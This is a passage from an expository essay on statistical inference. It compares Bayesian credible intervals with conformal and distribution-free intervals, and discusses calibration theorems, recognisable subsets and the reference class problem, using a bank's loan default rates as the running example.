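| 1,000 | 13.6% | 2% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10.4% | 74% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10.0% | 93% | 95% |

With 10 loans, the interval misses a default rate of 10% even if nobody defaults, because its lower end never falls below 36%. Coverage still averages 95% over the prior. The Beta(50, 50) prior assigns a probability below one in a billion billion to rates of 10% or less, so failures at those rates have almost no weight in the average.

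A flat prior is safer, but it doesn't guarantee coverage at every true rate either. Suppose the true rate is 0.02% and the bank has 100 loans. A 95% interval that leaves 2.5% of the posterior in each tail starts at 0.025% or higher whatever the data, so it never contains the true rate.

A good prior helps, though. With 100 loans, a true rate of 10% and a Beta(10, 90) prior, the interval is about 30% shorter than with a flat prior and covers the true rate more than 99% of the time. But the analyst cannot tell very reliably from 100 loans whether the prior is a good one.

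### Comparing like with like

Credible intervals are often much shorter than distribution-free ones. With 1,000 loans, a 95% credible interval under the flat prior extends about 1.9 points either side of its centre, while the interval from Hoeffding's inequality extends 4.3. This gap overstates how much longer an interval must be to be valid at every rate, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for labels as variable as fair coin flips. The exact binomial interval, which contains every rate that a binomial test would not reject, is a fairer comparison. It is also distribution-free, because the labels in a bin are independent draws with rate θ whatever the distribution of the features.

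Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers default.

| Method | 95% interval | Half its width | Coverage if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(50, 50) prior | 11.7% to 15.7% | 2.0 points | 2% |
| Flat prior | 8.3% to 12.0% | 1.9 points | 94.9% |
| Exact binomial | 8.2% to 12.0% | 1.9 points | 95.5% |
| Hoeffding | 5.7% to 14.3% | 4.3 points | over 99.99% |

The exact interval is almost identical to the credible interval from the flat prior, and it covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Hoeffding's interval is wider mostly because it uses a simpler bound.

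This changes the bank's decision for the middle score group. With Hoeffding's inequality and 90% confidence for all three groups at once, that group's range ran up to 22.9%, so 300 loans were not enough to decide whether to lend. The exact interval, with the same allowance for three groups, ends at 19.6%, so the bank can lend.

### When more data remove the effect of the prior

The first table shows that the influence of the Beta(50, 50) prior fades as the number of loans, N, grows. The prior shifts the average posterior mean by 40/(N + 100), while the observed rate has a typical error of 0.3/√N, so the ratio of the shift to the error is about 133/√N. This ratio falls below 1 only after about 18,000 loans. At 100,000 loans it is still 0.4, which is why coverage is 93% and not 95%.

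The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives the general result. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting parameter value, with the same spread as that estimate's sampling error. Credible intervals then coincide with ordinary confidence intervals, and their coverage tends to 1 − α. The theorem needs several conditions:

- The model has a fixed, finite number of parameters, and its likelihood is smooth.
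- The model is correct.
- The prior has positive density around the true value, and that value does not lie on the edge of the possible range.

An analyst who rules out rates below 20% will never arrive at 10%, because multiplying zero by any likelihood leaves zero.

Within one bin, the binomial model is correct by construction, so only the prior can mislead. When a model predicts default from features, its assumed form can also be wrong. In the earlier example of Platt scaling, the best logistic curve predicted 22% for a score group whose true rate was 10%. With more data, a Bayesian who assumes a logistic curve would get ever narrower credible intervals around 22% for that group, whatever the prior on the curve's two parameters.

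Dropping the logistic assumption and putting a prior on all possible curves makes the number of unknowns infinite, and the prior's influence may then never disappear. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed this in 1986 for the problem of locating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. With some natural-looking priors on the shape, the posterior concentrates on wrong values of the centre even with unlimited data. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020) cite this work in *Conformal Prediction* when they call the dependence on the prior particularly serious in nonparametric statistics.

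Similar failures occur with Gaussian processes, a standard family of priors over curves. In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) describe a theorem by Hadji and Szabó about the common practice of choosing the prior's smoothness from the same data. For a large class of true curves, the coverage of the resulting credible sets tends to zero. Widening the sets restores coverage, but only under extra assumptions about the curve.

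The coin-flip and settled worlds are a simple case in which more data does not reduce the influence of the prior. Suppose no two applicants share the same features, and an analyst gives the coin-flip world a prior probability of 95% and the settled world 5%. Any list of n outcomes has probability 1/2ⁿ in both worlds, so the posterior probabilities are still 95% and 5% after ten million loans. For every new applicant, the analyst can report the single value 0.5 as a 95% credible interval for π(X). If the settled world is the real one, this interval is wrong for every applicant. Barber's theorem rules out intervals this short only for methods that must be valid in both worlds.

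### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid's 1982 theorem seems to give a stronger guarantee than this. It concerns a coherent forecaster, whose forecasts all follow by Bayes' rule from a single probability distribution P over sequences of outcomes. On day i the forecaster announces pᵢ, the probability under P of rain (Yᵢ = 1) given all earlier outcomes. A rule then selects days using only information available before the outcome, for example all days on which the forecast is close to 30%. If the rule selects infinitely many days, then with probability 1 under P, the difference between the average forecast on those days and the fraction of them with rain converges to zero.

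The proof treats forecasting as a fair game:

1. Let sᵢ be 1 if the rule selects day i and 0 otherwise.
2. Under P, the expected value of sᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ) given the past is 0, because pᵢ is the conditional probability that Yᵢ = 1.
3. The running total of these terms is therefore a martingale, the winnings in a fair game, and no single term exceeds 1 in size.
4. The law of large numbers for martingales implies that the total, divided by the number of selected days, tends to 0 with probability 1.

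The forecaster needs to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. In the earlier example, a coin toss decides whether the economy is good, with a 5% default rate, or bad, with a 25% default rate. A forecaster who sees no outcomes gives every applicant a 15% probability of default, knowing that the actual rate will be either 5% or 25%.

Every probability in the theorem is the forecaster's own. An analyst who starts from a Beta(50, 50) prior is therefore certain of being calibrated in the long run. But if the true default rate is 10%, the analyst's forecasts, made one loan at a time, will add up to about 196 expected defaults over the first 1,000 loans, compared with about 100 actual defaults. In this example, the forecasts eventually approach the true rate because a single rate is easy to learn.

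David Oakes replied in 1985 with *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. The opponent from the earlier forecasting game, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, defeats any coherent forecaster too. Each forecast depends only on earlier outcomes, so this rule determines a single sequence of weather. In that sequence, every forecast differs by at least 50 percentage points from the frequency of rain on the days it was given.

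A sequence on which a coherent forecaster is miscalibrated does not refute Dawid's theorem, which implies that the forecaster gives that sequence probability zero. But another coherent forecaster could give the same sequence probability 1, and both would be certain of their own calibration. This certainty follows from coherence alone, so it is no evidence that the prior describes the world well. Dawid's theorem guarantees calibration only under the forecaster's own distribution, whereas a distribution-free guarantee must hold under every P.

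### Experiments with right and wrong priors

In a simulation, researchers can choose the true parameters, which the bank can't do with its default rate. In *Comparing the Bayes and typicalness frameworks*, Melluish, Saunders and colleagues (2001) used simulated data with real-valued labels to compare Bayesian intervals with conformal ones, which they built with what they called the typicalness framework. Each case had five features, distributed uniformly between −10 and 10. The label was a weighted sum of the features plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the weights came from a standard normal distribution. Both methods used ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated weights towards zero by an amount that depends on a setting, a. In Bayesian terms, the prior variance of the weights is 1/a.

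With a = 1, the prior was exactly right, and the Bayesian intervals were valid. With a = 10,000, the widths of the 90% intervals hardly changed, but only about 15% of the labels fell inside them.

The collapse occurs because, with 100 training cases, a prior this strong shrinks each weight to about a quarter of its true value. Predictions are then typically off by about 10, while the model assumes errors of about 1. The Bayesian interval's width depends on the features, a and the assumed noise, but not on the model's errors on past labels. The conformal intervals are based on those errors. They contained close to 90% of the labels for every a, but had to be roughly ten times as wide at a = 10,000 to do so.

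On real data, the Bayesian intervals were too narrow for cars' fuel consumption, and valid but much wider than the conformal ones for Boston house prices. For yes-or-no labels, a Bayesian classifier made too many errors at many confidence levels when its prior was wrong, and it also did so on a heart disease dataset.

Zeni and colleagues call this pattern a dualism. As the assumptions get worse, Bayesian intervals stay short but lose validity, while conformal intervals stay valid but grow longer. This difference matters in practice because a user can see that a long interval is uninformative. By contrast, Gammerman and Vovk (2008) warn in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* that the Bayes-optimal predictor gives misleading results under a wrong model, and that these "superficially look as good" as results under the right one.

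When the prior and model are right, a conformal interval is almost the same as the Bayesian one in large samples. Burnaev and Vovk (2014) prove this in *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression* for Bayesian and conformal intervals based on the same ridge regression, assuming normal noise. The difference between corresponding endpoints, multiplied by √n, tends to a normal distribution with mean 0. For 90% intervals, the standard deviation of that distribution is between 1.86 and 2.11 times that of the noise. With 1,000 cases, corresponding endpoints therefore typically differ by about 0.06 noise standard deviations, compared with a half-width of 1.64. The conformal interval is also valid for all i.i.d. data, even if the prior or model is wrong.

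### Conformal sets built from a Bayesian model

These results suggest using the Bayesian model to decide which labels look plausible, and conformal prediction to decide how many of them to include. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, do this with full conformal prediction:

1. Add the new case to the data with a candidate label y.
2. For every one of the n + 1 cases, compute the probability (or density) that the Bayesian model, updated on all n + 1 cases, gives to its label.
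3. Include y in the set if more than a share α of these n + 1 values are no larger than the new case's value.

Updating the model for each candidate label would be slow, since complex posteriors require long simulations. Fong and Holmes run the simulation once, without the new case, to get a sample of parameter values. They then weight each value by the probability it gives to the candidate label, so that the weighted sample approximates the updated posterior.

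The usual coverage proof applies because the updated model treats all n + 1 cases alike. If the cases are exchangeable, average coverage is at least 1 − α with any prior and any model, up to simulation error. This guarantee does not extend to the posterior probability given the bank's own data. The target has also changed from the default rate in a bin or π(X) to the next label. For a lender, these sets have the same drawbacks as other sets of the form {0}, {1} and {0, 1}.

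Fong and Holmes tested the method on 442 diabetes patients, with 10 measurements each and a target coverage of 80%. A sensible prior on the size of the noise gave good results. They then replaced it with a prior concentrated near zero noise. Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, repeated the test with their own method and a different split of the data.

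| Test and method | Coverage, sensible prior | Coverage, bad prior | Width, sensible prior | Width, bad prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Holmes: credible intervals | 80.6% | 56.3% | 1.84 | 1.14 |
| Fong and Holmes: conformal Bayes | 80.8% | 80.9% | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Wu and colleagues: credible intervals | 78.5% | 49.2% | 1.77 | 1.00 |
| Wu and colleagues: own method | 80.1% | 80.0% | 1.87 | 1.87 |

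Under the sensible prior, the conformal sets were about 2% wider than the credible intervals in the first test and about 6% wider in the second. The bad prior left their average widths unchanged.

Fong and Holmes simulated a case in which the model, rather than the prior, was wrong. The data came in five groups with different amounts of noise, but the model assumed the same amount everywhere. Credible intervals covered 52% of labels in the noisiest group and 100% in the quietest, although overall coverage was an acceptable 83%. Conformal intervals that rank the new case only against cases from its own group have a coverage guarantee within each group. They covered between 79% and 84% of labels in all five groups, and were twice as wide as the Bayesian intervals in the noisiest group and a third as wide in the quietest.

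On a dataset of breast tumours, again with a target of 80%, Fong and Holmes found that Bayesian sets contained the true label 99.0% of the time. A Bayesian set must contain at least one label, and the model is right about 98% of the time, so even sets with a single label would cover far more than 80%. This makes the result easy to misread. Fong and Holmes describe it as substantial over-coverage, and Wu and colleagues take a similar result to show that credible sets are unreliable without conformal correction. The conformal version reached 81.2% by returning an empty set for roughly one patient in five, which a doctor is unlikely to consider an improvement.

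Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, present a theorem by Peter Hoff about methods whose coverage is valid for every distribution. It concerns a conformal method that measures how well a label fits by the probability a Bayesian model gives it after training on all the other cases. Under mild conditions, no method with at least as much coverage for every distribution has smaller sets on average, where the average weights each distribution by its prior plausibility. The prior determines which distributions give small sets but does not affect whether the sets are valid.

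In their simulation, each of 20 observations was the number of successes in 20 trials with a success rate of 70%, and the task was to predict the next such number with 90% coverage. Under the prior Beta(½, ½), a common neutral choice, credible and conformal intervals both performed well. Under strong priors that conflicted with the data, the coverage of the credible intervals fell below 90%, while the conformal intervals kept theirs above 90% by becoming wider. The conformal intervals were narrowest when the prior mean was near the true success rate of 70%.

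Wu and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee than average coverage. They train the Bayesian model on one part of the data and choose the threshold on another, so that coverage is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − β over the calibration data. In their diabetes test, α and β were both 0.2, so coverage should be at least 80% for at least four in five calibration sets. With about 77 calibration cases, this requires average coverage of about 84% or 85%. The measured average was 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points between splits. Coverage was therefore probably below 80% in about half of the splits, so the published figures support average coverage but not the stronger guarantee.

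### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) derives conformal prediction from a Bayesian argument. Bayesian quadrature puts a prior on a function and estimates its integral from a few of its values. Here the integral is the average loss that a threshold will cause on future cases. For prediction sets, the loss is 1 if the set misses the label and 0 otherwise.

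1. Sort the n calibration losses from smallest to largest. They divide future cases into n + 1 groups according to which two calibration losses a future loss falls between.
2. The sizes of these groups are unknown. If the losses are i.i.d. with a continuous distribution, the sizes U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁ have the same joint distribution whatever the distribution of the losses. It is the distribution of the pieces of a stick cut at n random points.
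3. Assume the worst within each group, namely that every loss equals the upper end. In the last group, the upper end is the largest possible loss, B.
4. The average future loss is then at most L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B, where ℓ₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest loss.

Each group has an average size of 1/(n + 1), so the mean of L⁺ is (m + 1)/(n + 1) for prediction sets that miss m calibration labels. Requiring this mean to be at most α gives the threshold of split conformal prediction. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, the sets may miss up to 9 calibration labels, so the threshold is the 90th smallest misfit, as before.

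In this example, the full distribution of L⁺ matches the earlier distribution of the miss rate over calibration sets, which exceeds 10% nearly half the time. Snell and Griffiths therefore propose choosing the threshold so that L⁺ is at most α with a probability of, say, 95%, rather than relying on its mean alone. With 99 cases, this allows only 4 misses and moves the threshold to the 95th smallest misfit.

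They compared this rule with conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other losses. In 10,000 simulated trials with 10 calibration cases each, the loss exceeded its target in 20.92% of trials under conformal risk control and 0.11% under the new rule. They also tested both on MS-COCO, where the task is to list the objects in a photograph. With 1,000 calibration images, the loss exceeded its target in 43.76% of trials under conformal risk control and 5.11% under the new rule, while the average set grew only from 2.93 labels to 3.04. These results don't violate the guarantee of conformal risk control, which bounds only the average loss over calibration sets.

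Snell and Griffiths's bound on the posterior probability does not hold for every prior in the ordinary sense of "posterior", although they state that it does. The distribution of the group sizes in step 2 describes repeated calibration sets, and the sizes generally have a different distribution once an analyst has a prior and knows the losses. Suppose the prediction sets miss 10 of 100 calibration labels. L⁺ then gives a 95% chance that the true miss rate is at most 16.4%. But an analyst with a Beta(50, 50) prior on the miss rate has a Beta(60, 140) posterior, which has a mean of 30% and makes a rate as low as 16.4% almost impossible.

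For prediction sets, a frequentist guarantee still holds. The 16.4% figure is exactly the upper end of a one-sided 95% binomial confidence interval for 10 misses in 100. With the proposed threshold, coverage is at least 1 − α for at least 95% of calibration sets, whatever distribution the i.i.d. cases come from. For losses that take values other than 0 and 1, Snell and Griffiths prove only the Bayesian form of the bound, so the evidence that it holds over repeated calibration sets comes from their tests.

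## From a guarantee about a method to confidence in one forecast

A distribution-free guarantee describes a method over many uses, but a loan officer has one applicant and one output. People usually connect the two with an argument like this:

1. The method is right in 90% of its uses.
2. This forecast is one of those uses.
3. Nothing known about this use marks it as unusual.
4. So one should be 90% confident that this forecast is right.

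Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, argue that a method's success rate does not by itself justify the same confidence in one observed interval. Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, also rejected that step. In 1937 he asked whether an interval already computed from a sample contains the true value with the stated probability, and wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative". He advised acting as if the interval were right, because someone who always does so will seldom be wrong. That rule suits a bank that makes thousands of loans and cares about its total losses, but it does not justify a loan officer in believing anything about one applicant.

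### Whether this forecast is one of the method's uses

The guarantee applies to the method's success rate over many uses, mostly hypothetical, each with fresh calibration data. A bank calibrates once, and the resulting coverage may well be below the target. Many guarantees also give only a lower bound on coverage, so an interval as wide as Hoeffding's can deserve far more confidence than its stated 95%.

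Treating the present forecast as one of the method's uses is also a judgement, and it depends on what one knows. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit an exam. Someone who can't tell the students apart can reasonably use the group's failure rate as Karl's chance of failing. If they then learn that Karl is particularly bright, the group's rate stays the same, but they can no longer use it for him. Similarly, the bank may have good reason to treat its applicants as exchangeable until an officer reads one applicant's file.

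### Outputs that give themselves away

Even when an officer has no file to open, the output itself may show that this use of the method is unusual. For example, the procedure described earlier ignores the data and reports the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and the empty set otherwise. Its output contains the true value exactly 90% of the time, whatever that value is, so its guarantee is valid for every distribution. But an officer who sees the whole range knows that it contains the truth, and one who sees the empty set knows that it doesn't, so neither output justifies 90% confidence.

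Nobody would use this procedure, but sensible methods share its defect to some degree. A prediction set {0, 1} for a yes-or-no label is always right. If overall coverage is exactly 90% and a fraction a of applicants receive {0, 1}, the other sets are right only (0.9 − a)/(1 − a) of the time, which is 80% when a is one half. The conformal sets for breast tumours had an 80% target and were empty for about one patient in five. An empty set is always wrong, so the remaining sets must have been right almost every time.

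Physicists had the same problem when they estimated quantities that can't be negative, such as the mass of a neutrino, from measurements that can be negative. If a measurement x has normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, the true value is at most x + 1.64 in 95% of experiments. When x falls below −1.64, this upper limit is negative, and the 95% interval contains no possible value.

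### Recognisable subsets

In 1956 the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the term "recognisable subset" for a group of cases that one can pick out in advance and has a different probability from the whole. Buehler (1959) turned the idea into a betting game in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*. Cousins (2011) applies the game to the physicists' limit in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*. Peter announces x + 1.64 after each experiment and offers odds of 19 to 1 that the true value lies below it, which is fair for a 95% chance. Paula knows no more than Peter, but she chooses when to bet against him.

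If Paula bets only when x is below −1.64, she wins every time. She also profits in the long run if she bets whenever x is below 0.7, because Peter's limit is then right at most 93.4% of the time, whatever the true value, and the fair odds are at most about 14 to 1.

Buehler's definitions require the bias to have the same sign for every true value. Let γ be the stated coverage and C a set of possible observations.

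- C is relevant if, for some c > 0, the coverage given C is at most γ − c for every true value, or at least γ + c for every true value.
- C is semi-relevant if the coverage given C is below γ for every true value, or above γ for every true value, though the gap may be as small as one likes.

Without the words "for every true value", any data set would qualify, because the interval computed from it either contains the truth or doesn't, though Paula can't tell which way to bet.

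The definitions are easy to get around. If Peter reports the single value 0 whenever his interval would be empty, Paula loses when the true value is exactly 0, so her subset no longer counts as relevant. Cousins argues that this doesn't fix the problem, because coverage in that subset is as poor as before for every other true value.

Morey and colleagues give an example in which several reasonable methods disagree. A 10-metre submarine is lost, and its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length, and rescuers want a 50% interval for the hatch's position. One method takes the stretch between the bubbles, since each bubble is equally likely to fall on either side of the hatch. Another takes the midpoint of the bubbles plus or minus 1.46 metres. A Bayesian with a flat prior takes the middle half of the positions that the bubbles leave possible.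 If the bubbles are d metres apart, their midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 − d/2 metres of the hatch. This gives the following coverage.

| Distance between bubbles | Stretch between bubbles | Midpoint ± 1.46 m | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 5% | 31% | 50% |
| 2 m | 25% | 37% | 50% |
| 6 m | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| 9 m | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| All distances | 50% | 50% | 50% |

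For bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres, the first method gives an interval from 1 to 1.5 and the Bayesian method gives one from about −1.1 to 3.6. If both intervals had a 50% chance of containing the hatch, there would be no chance that it lies inside the longer interval but outside the shorter one. In Neyman's theory, a method is better if it excludes false values more often. By that standard, a trimmed version of the first method is the best of those that Morey and colleagues compare, although it has the same 5% coverage when the bubbles are half a metre apart.

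The Bayesian column is constant because of a general result that David Wallace proved in 1959. Suppose each interval has posterior probability γ under some proper prior (one whose total probability is 1). Then the average coverage within any subset C, weighted by how plausible each true value is given C, is also γ. Coverage within C therefore can't be below γ for every true value or above γ for every true value, because the average would then differ from γ.

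Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, use these ideas to defend confidence in a single interval. They propose that a stated confidence applies to an observed interval if nobody could profit from it in a betting market where everyone sees the data and knows the model. They prove that, under regularity conditions, confidence computed from the full likelihood has no relevant subsets. The theorem assumes a continuous measurement, so it applies only approximately to a count of defaults. For a large bin, it still supports roughly 95% confidence in one observed interval for the bin's default rate.

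### One applicant, several groups

Being confident about a bin's rate doesn't settle what to believe about one person in the bin. Suppose the bank has 1,000 past loans in a bin, and the new applicant in that bin drives a taxi and owns a home.

| Past loans in the bin | Loans | Defaults | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 8.2% to 12.0% |
| Taxi drivers | 100 | 30 | 30% | 21.2% to 40.0% |
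| Homeowners | 300 | 12 | 4% | 2.1% to 6.9% |
| Taxi drivers who own homes | 6 | 1 | 17% | 0.4% to 64% |

The bin's rate is below the bank's 20% limit and the taxi drivers' rate is above it, so the two rates lead to opposite decisions on the loan. Both intervals can still be correct, because they describe different groups. If the true rates equal those in the table, a forecast of 10% for everyone in the bin is calibrated. So is a forecast of 30% for taxi drivers and 7.8% for everyone else, because it divides the applicants differently. If the bank used the second forecast and turned down the taxi drivers, it would earn 550 units per 1,000 applicants in the bin instead of 500.

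This is the reference class problem again. In medicine, Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that valid methods using different risk factors can give one patient very different risks. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. In his view, the interpretations that escape it, such as a subjectivism that accepts any coherent beliefs, do so by giving no advice about what to believe.

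### Guarantees within named groups

One reply is to strengthen the guarantee by listing the groups the bank cares about, including overlapping ones, and requiring an accurate rate in each. As with bins, the tolerance grows slowly as the list gets longer. For a group of 100 loans and α = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tolerance of 14.8 points if the list has four groups and 22.3 points if it has a thousand. The tolerance is much larger for small groups, reaching 60 points for the six taxi drivers who own homes, even with the four-group list.

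Group guarantees can also leave an individual's forecast almost unconstrained. Suppose the bank requires the average forecast to match the observed rate in the bin as a whole, among taxi drivers, and among homeowners. It can then give the six taxi drivers who own homes any forecast from 0 to 100% and still meet all three requirements by slightly adjusting other people's forecasts.

Such guarantees work well for settling disputes about large groups. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* describes a procedure for two models that disagree about many people. The procedure groups the people to whom one model gives clearly higher probabilities than the other and counts their outcomes. At least one model's average forecast for that group must be wrong, so the procedure corrects that model and repeats. Each correction lowers the model's Brier score by the group's share of all cases times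 the square of the correction. For example, raising the forecast for taxi drivers from 10% to 30% lowers the score within the bin by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. The score can't fall below zero, so the process ends, and by then the two models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

No finite amount of data can extend this guarantee to every possible grouping, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) notes that one can't find, or even verify, a forecast that is right for all groupings. It argues that making many predictions at once reduces the problem, although statistics alone can't solve it for one person.

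### More detail and fewer loans

A second reply is to use the finest group available. Dawid makes this exact by judging forecasts on every subset that someone could select using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain. He calls forecasts valid if they use only that information and are calibrated on all those subsets. Two sets of forecasts that are valid for the same information must agree more and more closely as cases accumulate. This comes close to making individual risk a matter of fact, relative to that information.

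However, the agreement holds only in the limit, so changing the forecasts for any finite number of people, including this applicant, would not affect validity. No forecasting system guarantees validity for every possible sequence of outcomes either, for the reason behind Oakes's reply to Dawid.

Using more details also requires more data. If the drivers who own homes have a true rate near 17%, it takes about 600 of their loans to get a 95% interval of plus or minus three percentage points. These drivers make up 0.6% of the bin, so the bank would need about 100,000 loans in that bin. Dawid describes a choice between incisiveness, which comes from using all the details, and robustness, which comes from limiting them so that one can check the forecasts. For decisions such as parole, he suggests that a statute could specify which characteristics to use.

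### Conditioning on everything known

Bayesians reply that the officer should condition on everything in the file instead of choosing a group. This is appealing in the submarine example, where the Bayesian interval accounts for the distance between the bubbles. But its 50% probability also relies on a flat prior for the hatch's position, as Morey and colleagues acknowledge.

The officer knows of six loans that closely match that of the taxi driver who owns a home, and one of them defaulted. The officer also needs a prior, and could reasonably base it on any of the larger groups. Each prior in the table has the weight of 30 loans.

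| Prior based on | Posterior mean | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No group (flat prior) | 25.0% | Refuse |
| The bin, 10% | 11.1% | Lend |
| Taxi drivers, 30% | 27.8% | Refuse |
| Homeowners, 4% | 6.1% | Lend |

The reference class problem comes up again in the choice of a prior. A Bayesian could build a model in which occupation and home ownership each shift the risk by a fixed amount, and estimate both shifts from all 1,000 loans. That is better than picking a row of the table, but it assumes that the two effects combine in a simple way, and six loans are too few to test that assumption well.

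A flat prior is not a neutral solution. *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals* (2014), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses a 95% interval of 1.1 to 8.2 for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. Gelman accepts it as a confidence interval, but it makes little sense as a posterior interval, because real odds ratios are much more likely to be near 1.1 than near 8.2.

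*Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) concludes that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't solve the problem of assigning probabilities to individual cases, because one still has to say which objective facts should constrain the belief. Dawid tentatively suggests stating the odds at which one would bet, using all one knows about the person, and letting others check one's past forecasts against outcomes. A good record gives them limited confidence in the next forecast.

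### Coverage at the truths that remain plausible

Donald Rubin proposes a compromise in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*. Neyman judged a method by its lowest coverage over all true values, however far-fetched, while a strict Bayesian weights the true values by a prior that may be unreliable. Rubin lets the observed data decide which ones matter:

1. List possible true values and simulate many data sets from each.
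2. For each true value, record how often the method's interval contains it and how often the simulated data match the real data.
3. Prefer a method whose coverage is close to 95% at the true values that often produce matching data.

Suppose the bank observes 100 defaults in 1,000 loans, which makes a rate of 10% highly plausible. The credible interval from the Beta(50, 50) prior hardly ever covers that rate, so it would get a frowning face on Rubin's plot. Hoeffding's interval nearly always covers it and would get a neutral face, since such high coverage suggests that a shorter interval would do. The interval from the flat prior has coverage close to 95% and would get a smile. It fails at tiny default rates, which counts against it under Neyman's standard, but rates that low are implausible after 100 defaults.

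Rubin's check restricts the true values but still averages over all the data sets each value might produce, including those unlike the bank's own. The procedure that returns the whole range 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise therefore passes with a 90% target, because its coverage is 90% at every true value. It fails Buehler's test, which conditions on what the method reported.
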